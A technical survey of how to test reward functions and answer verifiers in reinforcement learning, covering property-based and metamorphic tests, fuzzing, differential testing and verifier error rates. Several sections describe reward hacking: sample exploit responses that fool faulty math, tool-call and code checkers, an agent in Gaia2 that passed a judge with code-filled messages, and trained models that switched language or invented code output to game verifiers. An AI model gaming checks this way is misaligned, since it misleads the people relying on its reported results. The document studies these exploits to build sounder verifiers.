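An agent that walks straight covers eight units in eight steps, while a random walk typically needs 96. Repeating each random action four times before drawing the next one reduces this to 24. Repetition doesn't help much with tasks that require specific choices in order. If a task requires ten correct choices in a row, each from four options, about one random attempt in a million succeeds. Starting from a recorded state partway through the task leaves fewer choices to guess.

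### The ICFP 2023 test harness

*Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (Varshosaz, Ghaffari and Johnsen, ICFP 2023) applied property-based testing to whole reinforcement learning programs. *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, 2025) reprints the paper in full and argues that many people use the same learning algorithms and so find most of the bugs in them, whereas each task definition is new and more likely to contain errors.

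The paper defines a task by eight components, including its states, actions, the rule for moving between states, the reward function and the condition for ending an episode. It also defines the correct update for a family of classic algorithms that keep a table of estimated values. A test can run an implementation of one of these algorithms alongside an executable version of this definition and compare their updates statistically.

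Six tests apply to every task. They check, for example, that an episode doesn't start in a final state and that every step leads to a state the agent can observe. Another test takes random actions under a time limit to see whether episodes end. The paper reports that this is effective for simple tasks. It also describes a check that the estimated values don't grow beyond what the computer can represent, which can happen because of a learning bug or a reward function that gives too much reward.

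Other tests are specific to one task. In the main example, a car has to brake before it hits an obstacle. Three tests check that its position never becomes negative, that braking doesn't move a stopped car, and that braking doesn't make a moving car go backward. All three correspond to bugs in the researchers' first version of the car's physics.

Only two of the tests shown for the car concern the reward itself. One requires that at equal speed, a car farther from the obstacle earns no less, and the other that at equal distance, a slower car earns no less. The reward is −100 if the car reaches the obstacle at position 10, and otherwise equals the braking action, a small negative number that penalizes hard braking. It doesn't depend on speed, so two cars at the same position with the same action always earn the same reward, and the speed test always passes. A strict version, requiring the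 slower car to earn more, would have failed and shown that the reward lacks the intended preference for slower cars.

The test of distance works only if one car has crashed and the other hasn't, so the generator has to produce such pairs. Ghaffari shows a default generator that draws positions between 0 and the largest number the computer can represent, about 10³⁰⁸. With uniform draws, both cars would have crashed in nearly every pair. The generator for the test of backward movement draws positions between 0 and 10, so neither car would have crashed in nearly every pair. Drawing from the car's actual range of 0 to 15 would put the cars on opposite sides of the obstacle in four pairs out of nine.

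To measure how many bugs the tests catch, the researchers generated mutants for eight tasks. A mutant is a copy of the code with one small deliberate change. The tests caught at least 90 percent of the mutants in six tasks. They did worst on a controller for drinking-water pumps, where 16 of 59 mutants survived, and on Mountain Car, where 7 of 31 survived. Ghaffari says mutants often survived because the generated inputs lacked extreme values. The generic tests alone caught almost half of all mutants, mainly by checking what the agent observes and when an episode ends. The generators for all the tasks took only 68 lines of code.

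We can learn little about reward bugs from these scores. The tool that produced the mutants can't change arithmetic in Scala, the language the harness is written in, so no mutant of a task replaced a minus sign with a plus. The effort-sign bug is this kind of error. The researchers used a script to swap plus and minus signs, but only in the learning algorithms, where the tests caught every swap.

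### Choosing source cases

In a metamorphic test, the follow-up case must also be valid. A quarter turn keeps every position inside the square room. But if a test moves the agent and the goal three units to the right, both must start at least three units from the right wall to stay inside the room. Drawing their first coordinates from −10 to 7 avoids having to discard cases later.

In *PSALM*, Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) studied how to spread source cases over the valid inputs. Their method divides the inputs into parts and samples from each in proportion to its size, so no large part is left out by chance. They prove that this is at least as likely to find a fault as purely random selection, however the tester divides the inputs.

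The proof allows fractions of a test case, so rounding to whole numbers can make the method slightly worse in practice. It was tested on 184 mutants of eight ordinary programs, none of which was a reward function. Compared with random selection, it was more likely to catch the mutant in 47 percent of cases and less likely in 6 percent. The gains varied widely between programs. The average chance of catching a mutant rose from 8 to 26 percent for an income tax program and from 6 to 28 percent for a program that compares dates, but it barely changed for several others.

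Spreading the cases evenly doesn't help find the stray-bonus bug. If a tester divides the room into 100 equal squares and generates one step that ends in each, the chance of hitting the forgotten box is 1 in 10,000, the same as for 100 random steps. Dividing the inputs according to the program's branches would work much better. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm starts by taking one case from every part, however small, so if the box were its own part, the test would be certain to include a step that ends there.

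Symbolic execution can produce such a division. It runs a program with symbols in place of numbers and records the conditions under which the program takes each path. Ghaffari applied it to the transition and reward code of simulated tasks to group similar states and make learning easier. Testers could use the same technique, since the `if` statement that adds the stray bonus would create a separate path whose conditions give the box's exact boundaries. However, the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of branches, and a loop can create infinitely many. The technique is therefore more practical for a short hand-written reward function than for a full physics simulator.

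## Fuzzing the verifiers that reward language models

The generators described so far draw numbers from known ranges. A verifier for a language model takes text as input, and nearly every random string is gibberish that any verifier rejects. It is more effective to start with plausible responses and alter them, as modern fuzzers do.

### Feedback-guided fuzzing

A feedback-guided fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, called seeds. It picks a seed, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. As *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) explains, a changed input counts as interesting if it reaches code that no earlier input reached. The fuzzer then adds it to the seeds and mutates it further:

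```python
def fuzz(seeds, mutate, run):
    queue, seen = list(seeds), set()
    while True:
        x = mutate(random.choice(queue))
        branches = run(x)                  # branches of the program that x executes
        if not branches <= seen:           # at least one of them is new
            seen |= branches
            queue.append(x)
```

*The afl-fuzz approach* describes this loop for AFL++, an open-source fuzzer. Its mutations include flipping bits, substituting special numbers, deleting blocks and splicing two seeds together.

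Keeping partial successes lets a fuzzer reach code that random inputs almost never reach. In the room example, the stray bonus depends on an `if` statement with four comparisons, one for each side of the forgotten box. About one random step in 1,000 ends between the box's left and right sides. A fuzzer that tracks each comparison separately keeps such a step, and then needs about 1,000 changes to the other coordinate to land in the box. The whole search takes a few thousand steps, compared with about a million for random testing.

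AFL++ still wouldn't report the bug, because it reports only crashes and hangs, and a reward of 100 causes neither. The tester has to add an oracle, such as the range rule.

For many verifier bugs, code coverage doesn't help find the inputs that trigger them. Suppose the problem is 7 × 8 and a math checker compares the first number in the response with 56. The responses "The answer is 56" and "56 is tempting, but the answer is 54" execute the same code, and both earn a reward of 1. Once the fuzzer has tried a response without a number, one that starts with the right number and one that starts with a wrong number, it has covered every branch, so it discards the exploit for reaching no new code.

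### Differential testing

When no oracle is available to give the correct output, a tester can use differential testing, which means running two programs that should behave alike on the same inputs and inspecting the cases where they differ. According to *N-Version Assessment and Enhancement of Generative AI* (2024), developers most often compare a program with its own older version, because truly different versions are hard to get. Verifiers are an exception, since several independent math checkers are freely available.

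Differential testing and coverage-guided fuzzing work well together. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) points out that differential testing without coverage guidance may repeat the same code paths and miss bugs in rarely used ones. A tester can combine the two methods by writing a small program that runs both verifiers on the same input and crashes when they disagree. An ordinary fuzzer will then report disagreements as crashes, although AFL++ saves a crash only if its path through the code includes something that earlier crashes didn't.

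The feedback can also come from the comparison itself. *The HTTP Garden* (2024), which looks for differences in how web servers read the same requests, uses a measure from an earlier fuzzer called NEZHA. That measure favors inputs that produce a new combination of paths across the programs, even if each path has been seen before. A fuzzer with this feedback would keep the response about 56 and 54 because it takes the "match" path in the checker that reads the first number and the "no match" path in a checker that reads the final answer, a combination no ordinary response produces.

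If two verifiers should accept the same answers but disagree, at least one is wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the two can share a bug.

### Error rates

Three rates describe how a verifier performs on a set of test cases:

false-positive rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

false-negative rate = correct answers rejected / all correct answers

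disagreement rate = cases where two verifiers differ / all cases

Only the disagreement rate can be computed without knowing which answers are correct. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a strict symbolic checker and a language-model judge graded the same 400 math answers and disagreed on 59 (15 percent). In all 59, the judge accepted the answer and the checker didn't. The count alone can't show whether the judge was too lenient or the checker too strict.

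The same study found no false positives from the strict checker and put an upper limit of 0.75 percent on their rate. It used the "rule of three": if something never happens in n tries, its rate is probably below 3/n. The study set n to all 400 answers, but the false-positive rate as defined above covers only wrong answers. The checker rejected 183 answers, so if it accepted no wrong ones, the sample contained at most 183 wrong answers. The upper limit should therefore be at least 3/183, or 1.6 percent.

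Many studies report precision and recall instead. Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, which equals 1 minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it depends on how often the model that wrote the answers is right. For example, a verifier might have a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a false-negative rate of 10 percent. If 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, it accepts 450 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, for a precision of 99 percent. On hard problems where only 10 of 1,000 answers are correct, the same verifier accepts 9 correct answers and about 10 wrong ones, so more than half of the rewards go to wrong answers.

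### Ray's planted bugs

Ray applied differential testing to three small verifiers. Ray defined tasks with known answers, generated altered responses, ran a faulty and a strict verifier on each response, saved every verdict, and computed error rates from them. Each alteration had a named type, such as "wrong argument value", so Ray knew in advance whether the response was correct.

The tasks were simple arithmetic, short Python functions and tool calls. A tool call is a structured message in which a model asks another program to do something, such as send an email. It usually takes the form of JSON, a text format made of named fields. Ray planted 11 bugs, which the following invented responses illustrate:

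| Verifier | Planted bug | A response that triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Reads the first number | "56 is tempting, but the answer is 54" |
| Math | Needs no marked final answer | Working that mentions 56 but never settles on an answer |
| Math | Ignores contradictions | "Final answer: 56. Final answer: 54" |
| Math | Has a loose tolerance | "Final answer: 56.3" |
| Tool call | Checks only that required fields exist | An email to the wrong person |
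| Tool call | Ignores extra fields | An email with an unrequested extra recipient |
| Tool call | Keeps one of two duplicate fields | An email with two "to" fields, one of them wrong |
| Tool call | Extracts JSON from surrounding text | A correct call after the words "Do not send this" |
| Code | Runs only the visible tests | A function that returns stored answers to those tests |
| Code | Accepts printed text | A function that prints the expected result but returns nothing |
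| Code | Has no time limit | A loop that never ends |

Over ten runs with different random seeds, the faulty verifiers had average false-positive rates of 0.832 for math, 0.869 for tool calls and 0.557 for code. The strict verifiers accepted none of the wrong responses.

Ray then repaired the faulty verifiers one step at a time and counted the remaining false positives:

| Verifier | Before repair | After each repair, in order |
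|---|---|---|
| Math | 100 of 120 | Require a marked final answer: 28. Reject contradictions: 28. Tighten the tolerance: 0 |
| Tool call | 437 of 500 | Check the tool name: 374. Check the argument values: 187. Reject extra fields: 124. Reject duplicate fields: 62. Accept only exact JSON: 0 |
| Code | 55 of 100 | Check returned values, not printed text: 26. Add hidden tests: 0. Check the function name: 0. Add a time limit: 0 |

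A developer can use this kind of table to choose which repair to make first, but the counts depend on the order of the repairs. The contradiction check removed nothing because none of the 28 remaining responses contained a contradiction it could detect. It might have removed many if it had come first.

The counts also depend on the fuzzer. Ray's fuzzer used eight kinds of alteration for tool calls, and all the counts in that row are close to multiples of one eighth of 500. Apparently the faulty verifier accepted nearly every response of seven kinds, and each repair blocked one or more whole kinds. Adding a ninth kind that the verifier already rejected would have lowered the false-positive rate from about 0.87 to about 0.78 without changing the verifier. These rates therefore show which kinds of wrong response the verifier accepts, but not how often a real model would produce them.

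### Verifiers that never read the answer

Ray also ran some of the altered responses through existing open-source software. The table shows the results, where coverage is the share of cases that the program could parse at all:

| Program | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 90% |
| Final-answer checker built on SymPy | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76% |
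| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | no correct responses in the test | 0% |

The ten wrong responses that math-verify accepted all mentioned the right value in a sentence without marking it as the final answer. Whether this is a bug depends on the task's instructions. If they require a marked answer, a policy could learn to mention likely values without committing to one.

The perfect score for jsonschema, a program that checks whether JSON data has the required structure, means very little. It couldn't parse any of the 80 strings, so it never checked their structure. A program that rejected everything would score the same. The test also needs a set of correct tool calls that the program must accept, just as a control reward needs a scripted success alongside the do-nothing test.

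The SymPy checker accepted all 40 correct responses, so every response it failed to parse was wrong. Ray presents the checker as an example of the drawbacks of strictness because it accepted fewer responses and parsed fewer formats than math-verify, but this test shows no such drawback.

### Searching for exploits with few queries

The saved disagreements can guide further fuzzing. Ray kept the responses that the faulty verifier accepted and the strict one rejected, rewrote them and tested them again. After one such round, the share of cases that were exploits rose from between 51 and 89 percent, depending on the task, to 100 percent.

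In another experiment, a search received only the faulty verifier's reward, as a policy would during training. It found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 math trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries in every trial. However, the search drew from a fixed pool of response templates, many of which were exploits. If three quarters of a pool are exploits, two random draws will include one with a probability of 1 − 0.25², or about 94 percent. The result is therefore better evidence about the pool than about how quickly a language model would find an exploit.

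Ray also let two simple optimizers adjust how often they used each template. With the faulty math verifier as the reward, one of them reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 15 percent of its responses. With the strict verifier as the reward, the average reward and the strict verifier's acceptance rate were equal by construction.

These results are evidence only about the testing method, because Ray didn't train a language model. A trained model could write responses that resemble none of the templates. Ray also planted the bugs, chose the alterations and wrote the repairs, so it isn't surprising that the repaired verifiers passed. As Ray acknowledges, the strict verifier is only a stand-in for the truth. It may have bugs that no alteration triggers.

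### Gaia2's tests and the exploit they missed

Verification is harder in *Gaia2* because the verifier checks a whole series of actions in a simulated smartphone. It compares the actions that change something, such as sending an email, with a reference list. Details like the email's ID must match exactly, while a language-model judge compares free text. An action must come after the actions it depends on, and an action with a set time may be at most 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

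The researchers tested the verifier on altered copies of the reference actions. Under the rules above, for example, swapping two independent actions should not change the verdict, while replying to the wrong email should turn a pass into a failure. Such tests run quickly and need no labels. But the researchers caution that the tests catch only behavior someone anticipated, and that the altered sequences may not resemble what an agent really does.

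Both problems show up in the exploit that appeared in training, in which an agent overwhelmed the judge with code. In the published example, the agent was supposed to name the person the user had the most events with. Instead, it sent a message full of nested conditions and unfilled template fields that named nobody, and the judge accepted it. A tester who alters correct messages is unlikely to produce a message like this.

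The researchers also labeled 450 recorded runs by hand, and on these the verifier had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. A simpler verifier, which gave all the actions and criteria to a language model at once, had a precision of 0.53, so nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures. Real runs are a better sample than altered reference actions, but they only show how agents behave before training has led them to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

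*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, recommends measuring a verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. It cites a verifier that judges answers without a reference solution. That verifier's false-positive rate rose from 32 to 83 percent as stronger models wrote the answers.

### The cost of strictness

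A verifier can avoid false positives by accepting only answers in a form it can fully parse, but it then rejects correct answers in other forms. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *From Accuracy to Robustness* for three widely used math checkers based on hand-written rules. The checkers' precision was above 99 percent, but they rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average and 22 percent on a difficult set of problems. They did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are complicated and can take many forms.

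*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that another rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5 percent of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The 38.5 percent is a share of the rejected answers rather than of all correct answers, so it isn't the checker's false-negative rate. If the checker had accepted 700,000 correct answers, for example, that rate would be about 11 percent. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the reference solution.

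Some rejections have trivial causes. Mathematicians and language models often write formulas in LaTeX, a markup language in which the commands `\frac` and `\dfrac` both produce fractions and differ only in printed size. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) shows a case in which math-verify failed to match two versions of one quarter, one written with each command.

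Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, used metamorphic testing to find such cases systematically. Like the renaming tests for logic tasks, the method creates follow-up cases whose correct verdict is known in advance. Xin took 4,990 correct answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a space or using the other fraction command. Any rejection is then a certain false negative. Other changes, such as adding 1 to the answer, make it wrong, so any acceptance is a certain false positive. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers, and it blamed each verifier only for rejecting forms that it claims to handle:

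| Verifier | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Verdict returned |
|---|---|---|
| Text-cleaning checker from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Three-stage checker ending in SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
| math-verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The last two rows show the same library with different settings, which gave different results on 49.9 percent of the rewrites. With the LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures. For example, adding a period after the fraction one half turned a pass into a failure. These percentages don't estimate how often the verifiers fail in training, because the kinds of rewrite aren't equally common in real answers.

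The SymPy checker was right about every rewrite it judged, but it returned no verdict on the 2,696 that involved sets or unreduced fractions. The DeepSeek-Math checker, which doesn't claim to handle those forms, rejected all of them. A tester who skips crashes when comparing the two checkers would miss all of these rejections and see disagreement on only 0.4 percent of the rewrites that both judged.

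The SymPy checker also gave false positives when the correct answer was large. It accepts numbers within a relative tolerance of 0.0001, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up. For example, 9,001 fails against 9,000 because the relative error is 0.00011, but 10,001 passes against 10,000 because the error is exactly 0.0001. The false-positive rate over all sizes was 16 percent, but it would have been zero if the generator had drawn only answers below 10,000.

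### Which errors do more harm in training

A rule-based verifier can be more accurate than a more permissive one. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, in which a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4 percent and no false positives. A language-model verifier had a false-negative rate of 16.2 percent and a false-positive rate of 33.6 percent.

If a verifier's errors are random, they shrink the average training signal by a factor that Gupta and Joshi call J:

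J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

On MATH-500, J is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. J weighs both kinds of error equally, but false positives seem to do more harm. In one coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained without verifier errors scored 20.8. Models trained with J at 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

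The difference can be much larger when the errors follow a pattern, as errors caused by bugs do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in an exact verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and trained two small language models with each version. False negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid the format and ended up about as accurate as with the exact verifier. They also got around a verifier that rejected every answer in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

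False positives had lasting effects. In one version, the verifier accepted any response containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6 percent with the exact verifier, 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6 percent when it was "python". Models could put "Certainly" in front of a proper calculation, but to use the word "python" they wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output, so they learned to stop calculating.

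Another version, like the SymPy checker, accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, but with a much looser tolerance. Within about 50 steps, nearly every response earned the reward and accuracy stopped improving. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. This stricter verifier had fewer false positives at the start but led to worse results, apparently because the models learned to guess too high or too low.

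These experiments support using strict verifiers, but only when a model can learn to avoid their false negatives. Ray's most effective math repair, requiring a marked final answer, should do little harm because a model can learn to mark its answer. But a model can't avoid a false negative that affects every correct answer to a problem. Training usually compares several responses to the same problem, and if all of them get 0, the model learns nothing from that problem. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the rule-based checker found no correct response for half of the problems. When language models graded the same responses, the share was 35 percent.

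### Recovering rejected answers

Developers can avoid rejecting some correct answers without accepting more wrong ones. Removing stray spaces and a final period before the comparison would fix most of the failures that Xin found with math-verify's LaTeX setting. But rules like these can't cover every form an answer might take, so some developers add a language model to recheck the answers that a strict checker rejects.

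Xu and colleagues trained a small model for this purpose. Gupta and Joshi report that it improves accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and makes each training step take 6 percent longer, but they note that nobody has reported the model's false-positive rate. This rate matters because a combined verifier accepts every wrong answer that either part accepts.

Huang and colleagues tested the same arrangement with several second verifiers. With an ordinary small language model, the trained policy averaged 57.3 percent on six math tests, compared with 55.0 percent for rules alone. They then trained the small model further to recognize correct answers. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But it did worse than the original model when used as the second verifier in training, because the policy learned to exploit it, and the best score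 was 55.6 percent.

Huang and colleagues tested the verifiers by replacing answers with patterns such as empty characters and garbled text. These patterns easily fooled every verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Verifiers that output only the verdict were much harder to fool, and a policy trained with one of them showed no sign of exploiting it.

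## Which reward bugs the tests catch, and at what cost

Mutation testing estimates how many bugs a quarter-turn test and a loop test would find in a new reward function. The tester runs both tests on mutants, which are copies of the reward function with one small deliberate bug each. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original function but fails on the mutant.

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that behave differently from the original

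The denominator leaves out equivalent mutants, which no test can kill. For example, replacing a₁² with |a₁|² in the room's effort penalty changes the code but not the reward.

A more common measure is code coverage, the share of the program that the tests execute. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, rejects it because higher coverage doesn't always mean finding more bugs. Coverage is especially uninformative for a short reward function, because a few random steps execute every line of the effort penalty whether or not any test checks its sign. *Etna* uses hand-made mutants rather than automatically generated ones, which ensures that each mutant violates part of the specification.

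Researchers disagree about how much a mutation score reveals about real bugs. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that detecting mutants correlates with detecting real faults. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) cites evidence that the correlation is weak among test suites of the same size, and adds that nobody has established what counts as a good score. A score is therefore most useful for comparing tests on the same mutants.

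### The four bugs in the room

The four faulty programs in the room example are hand-made mutants. If one random case exposes a bug with probability p, then 100 independent cases expose it with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

The table gives this probability for six tests. The range check compares the total reward with the bound of 10√2. The push test is the strict monotonicity test of effort, run with a randomly chosen wall, and the closer-step test is the strict monotonicity test of progress. "Yes" means a probability above 99.99 percent, and "never" means that no input can expose the bug.

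| Test | Effort-sign | Clipped-progress | One-axis | Stray-bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | 1 in 700 | never | never | 1 in 10,000 |
| Left-right reflection | never | never | never | 1 in 5,000 |
| Quarter turn | never | never | yes | 1 in 5,000 |
| Push at a wall | yes | never | yes | never |
| Closer step | never | yes | about 1 in 11 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Out-and-back loop | yes | yes | never | 1 in 5,000 |

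Most entries are "yes" or "never", so the choice of test matters far more than the number of cases. Twenty cases would catch the first three bugs almost as reliably as 100. Running 10,000 cases of every test would still miss the stray bonus about 92 percent of the time.

Small details of a test can also determine whether it catches a bug. The push test catches the one-axis bug only because it sometimes uses the top or bottom wall. The closer-step test occasionally catches the same bug by luck, when two steps end at almost the same distance and the missing penalty reverses their order.

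Together, the six tests nearly always kill three of the four mutants, for a score of 75 percent. The quarter turn and the loop get the same score by themselves. But the score counts every bug equally, while an optimizer can gain far more from some than from others. In one episode, an agent can collect up to about 200 points through the effort-sign bug, 6,870 through the clipped-progress bug, almost nothing through the one-axis bug and nearly 100,000 through the stray bonus. The tests catch the first three, which together account for about 7 percent of the points available from all four bugs.

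A different set of mutants would also change the score. Suppose a misplaced decimal point changes the effort weight from 0.1 to 1. The program still penalizes effort, treats all directions alike and gives no reward for loops, so it passes all six tests on every input. A tester could catch the error by checking one step against a hand-calculated value, which is a reason to keep a few example-based tests.

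### Evidence from ordinary software

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) studied 426 programs that use Hypothesis. It sorted their property-based tests into 12 categories and ran mutation testing on 40 of the programs. The average property-based test found about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. Of the mutants that property-based tests found, 76 percent were found within the first 20 inputs.

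The factor of 50 compares individual tests and doesn't account for effort. A property takes longer to write than a typical unit test, and it runs on many inputs. The 76 percent excludes mutants that no input exposed, so it doesn't show that 20 inputs are enough.

In this study, tests that look for exceptions, check types or check whether a collection contains an item were over 19 times as effective as other kinds. Few reward bugs cause such errors, so these tests would miss most of the bugs described so far. The study shows that property-based tests can find many mutants in ordinary Python code, but its detection figures don't apply to reward functions.

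### Reward faults in surveys of real bugs

Studies of real faults in reinforcement learning programs give some idea of how often the reward is to blame. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) examined 761 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues and ended up with 27 faults of 11 types, none in the reward function.

This doesn't show that reward bugs are rare. Nikanjam and colleagues excluded common programming errors, which could easily include a plus sign in place of a minus. When they asked 19 developers and researchers what the list lacked, three mentioned how a problem is defined, including its reward function. They replied that such problems were not directly related to faults in the programs.

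Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, looked at 2,787 posts and other records and did find reward faults. Of their 48 fault types, 8 come under the heading "Reward function":

| Fault type | Could a test of the reward function catch it? |
|---|---|
| Potential not zero at the end of an episode | Yes, with a one-line property |
| Reward not defined for all behavior | Only if the generator produces the missing behavior |
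| Poorly chosen reward function, such as badly balanced terms | Only with comparisons between whole trajectories |
| Reward given too rarely | Partly, by counting how often random or recorded runs earn anything |
| Missing scaling, unnecessary scaling, or scaling applied in the wrong order (three types) | Rarely, because a rescaled reward usually keeps its symmetries and its order |
| Poorly chosen discount factor | No, because it belongs to the training algorithm |

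The second column is an assessment based on the tests described above, not a finding of the study. One type in six concerns the reward, but the share of bugs may differ because a single type can cover one report or dozens. Most of the eight types are design problems rather than coding errors.

Thomas and colleagues then turned the fault types into 15 ways of creating mutants and implemented 8 of them. The two that change the reward itself, by making it rarer or changing its scale, were not among the 8. Making the reward rarer, for example, requires knowing how each environment computes it. The only mutation they implemented in the reward category changes the discount factor.

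### Tests of policies

Most research on testing in reinforcement learning concerns the trained policy. In *MDPMORPH*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied nine metamorphic relations to trained agents, some of which compare an agent's behavior from related starting states. To measure detection, they created faulty agents, called mutants, by altering the agents' neural networks, for example by changing weights or whole layers. On average, a relation detected 84 percent of the mutants, and every mutant failed at least one relation. The rate depends heavily on the task. In a companion paper, *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMORPH*, one relation detected 54 percent of the mutants in CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and all of them in LunarLander.

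The 84 percent doesn't measure how well the tests catch reward bugs, because all the mutants are damaged agents and the reward function stays the same. Each relation has a threshold for how much two runs may differ, and the tool adjusts it until the original agent never fails. This assumes that the original agent is correct, so the tool can only find faults that later versions introduce. If the original agent had learned to pace back and forth for the clipped-progress reward, the tool would treat pacing as normal.

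Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzers with random testing. Each had 12 hours to find starting conditions under which a trained agent failed, for example by falling over or crashing a car. To exclude impossible tasks, they counted a failure only if a second agent succeeded under the same conditions. The table shows the average number of distinct failures for random testing and for the best and worst fuzzers overall:

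| Task | Random testing | MDPFuzz | SeqDivFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 5,731 | 5,861 | 1,048 |
| BipedalWalker | 8,026 | 11,945 | 97 |
| CARLA driving simulator | 157 | 291 | 77 |

Random testing beat most of the fuzzers on the two simpler tasks because it ran more cases in the same time. The same may hold for reward functions, where each case runs even faster, but this experiment didn't test them. It counted bad outcomes for the policy as failures, and these can occur even when the reward function is correct.

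*Gimitest* also tests policies. Its documentation gives an example in which a spaceship hits the ground at high speed because its reward favors fast landing too strongly. A policy test can reveal a reward problem indirectly, but only after someone has trained an agent, and only if the test evaluates the landing by something other than the reward. Kang and colleagues' fuzzer, AgentFuzz, instead counts an episode as a failure if its total reward falls below a threshold. An exploit earns a high reward, so AgentFuzz would count it as a success.

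Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) similarly rely on the reward in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. They extract rules from a policy, extend them to symmetrical situations and force the agent to follow the extended rules. If the agent then earns more reward, they conclude that the policy had a weakness. How well this works depends on how well the reward function measures success.

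No published study appears to report what share of bugs in hand-written reward functions these tests catch. The closest evidence comes from Varshosaz, Ghaffari and Johnsen, who scored tests on whole task definitions, and from Ray, who planted 11 bugs in verifiers but measured how many wrong answers the verifiers accepted. A direct study would need mutants of many real reward functions, tests written by people who hadn't seen the mutants, and a measure of how much reward an optimizer could gain from each bug the tests missed.

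### Cheap bugs, unthought-of properties and omitted outcomes

Until someone runs such a study, the examples suggest, as a rough guide, that tests catch a bug with little effort when it breaks an obvious rule on a large share of inputs. A wrong sign, a wrong index, a reward that favors one direction, and a loop of actions that yields a net positive reward usually fit this description. A tester can write the relevant rules without knowing where the bug is, because the same few rules apply to many tasks.

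Other bugs break rules that are just as simple, but tests catch them only if someone thinks of the rule. Examples are the Gymnasium error that gave a healthy reward to a fallen robot and the driving rewards that ranked a crash above a parked car. Once a tester has the right rule, a few cases expose the error.

The room's intended formula has this kind of problem. Without discounting, an agent that starts at (8, 0) earns 179.2 by walking to the goal in eight steps. If it instead moves to (1, 0) in 999 tiny steps and then takes one full step to the goal, it uses less effort and earns about 179.9. The formula has no term for time, so the best policy delays reaching the goal until the episode is almost over. All six tests pass, and so would a comparison with the formula itself, because the program computes the formula as the designer wrote it. A trajectory test that requires a faster trip to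 earn more would fail.

The tests miss some mistakes because they repeat them. Suppose the designer adds a wall across the room with a gap at one end, but still measures progress by straight-line distance. The reward now favors moving toward the wall instead of the gap. The same designer will probably use straight-line distance in the closer-step test too, so the program will pass. A colleague who writes the test from the task description, without looking at the code, is more likely to measure distance along the route.

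The last group consists of outcomes that the reward function's inputs don't represent. Imagine a vase in the room whose condition is not part of the state. One agent knocks it over and another walks past it, but the program receives the same positions and actions for both. For any reward function R(s, a, s′),

if (s₁, a₁, s₁′) = (s₂, a₂, s₂′), then R(s₁, a₁, s₁′) = R(s₂, a₂, s₂′)

The program therefore can't penalize the broken vase, and no test generated from these inputs alone can distinguish the two cases. Someone has to notice the omission and add the vase to the state before a monotonicity test can check that breaking it lowers the reward.

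### The cost of writing and running tests

Running these tests on a short reward function takes very little time. If one call takes 10 microseconds, a million quarter-turn tests with two calls each take 20 seconds, plus the testing tool's overhead.

Tests that need whole episodes take longer. In 12 hours of random testing per environment, Kang and colleagues ran 444,764 episodes of BipedalWalker and 2,377 of CARLA, or about 0.1 and 18 seconds per episode. At those speeds, comparing 100 pairs of new trajectories would take about 20 seconds in BipedalWalker and an hour in CARLA. Judging a change by its effect on training takes far more computing time. Thomas and colleagues trained ten agents on each original program and ten more on each mutant.

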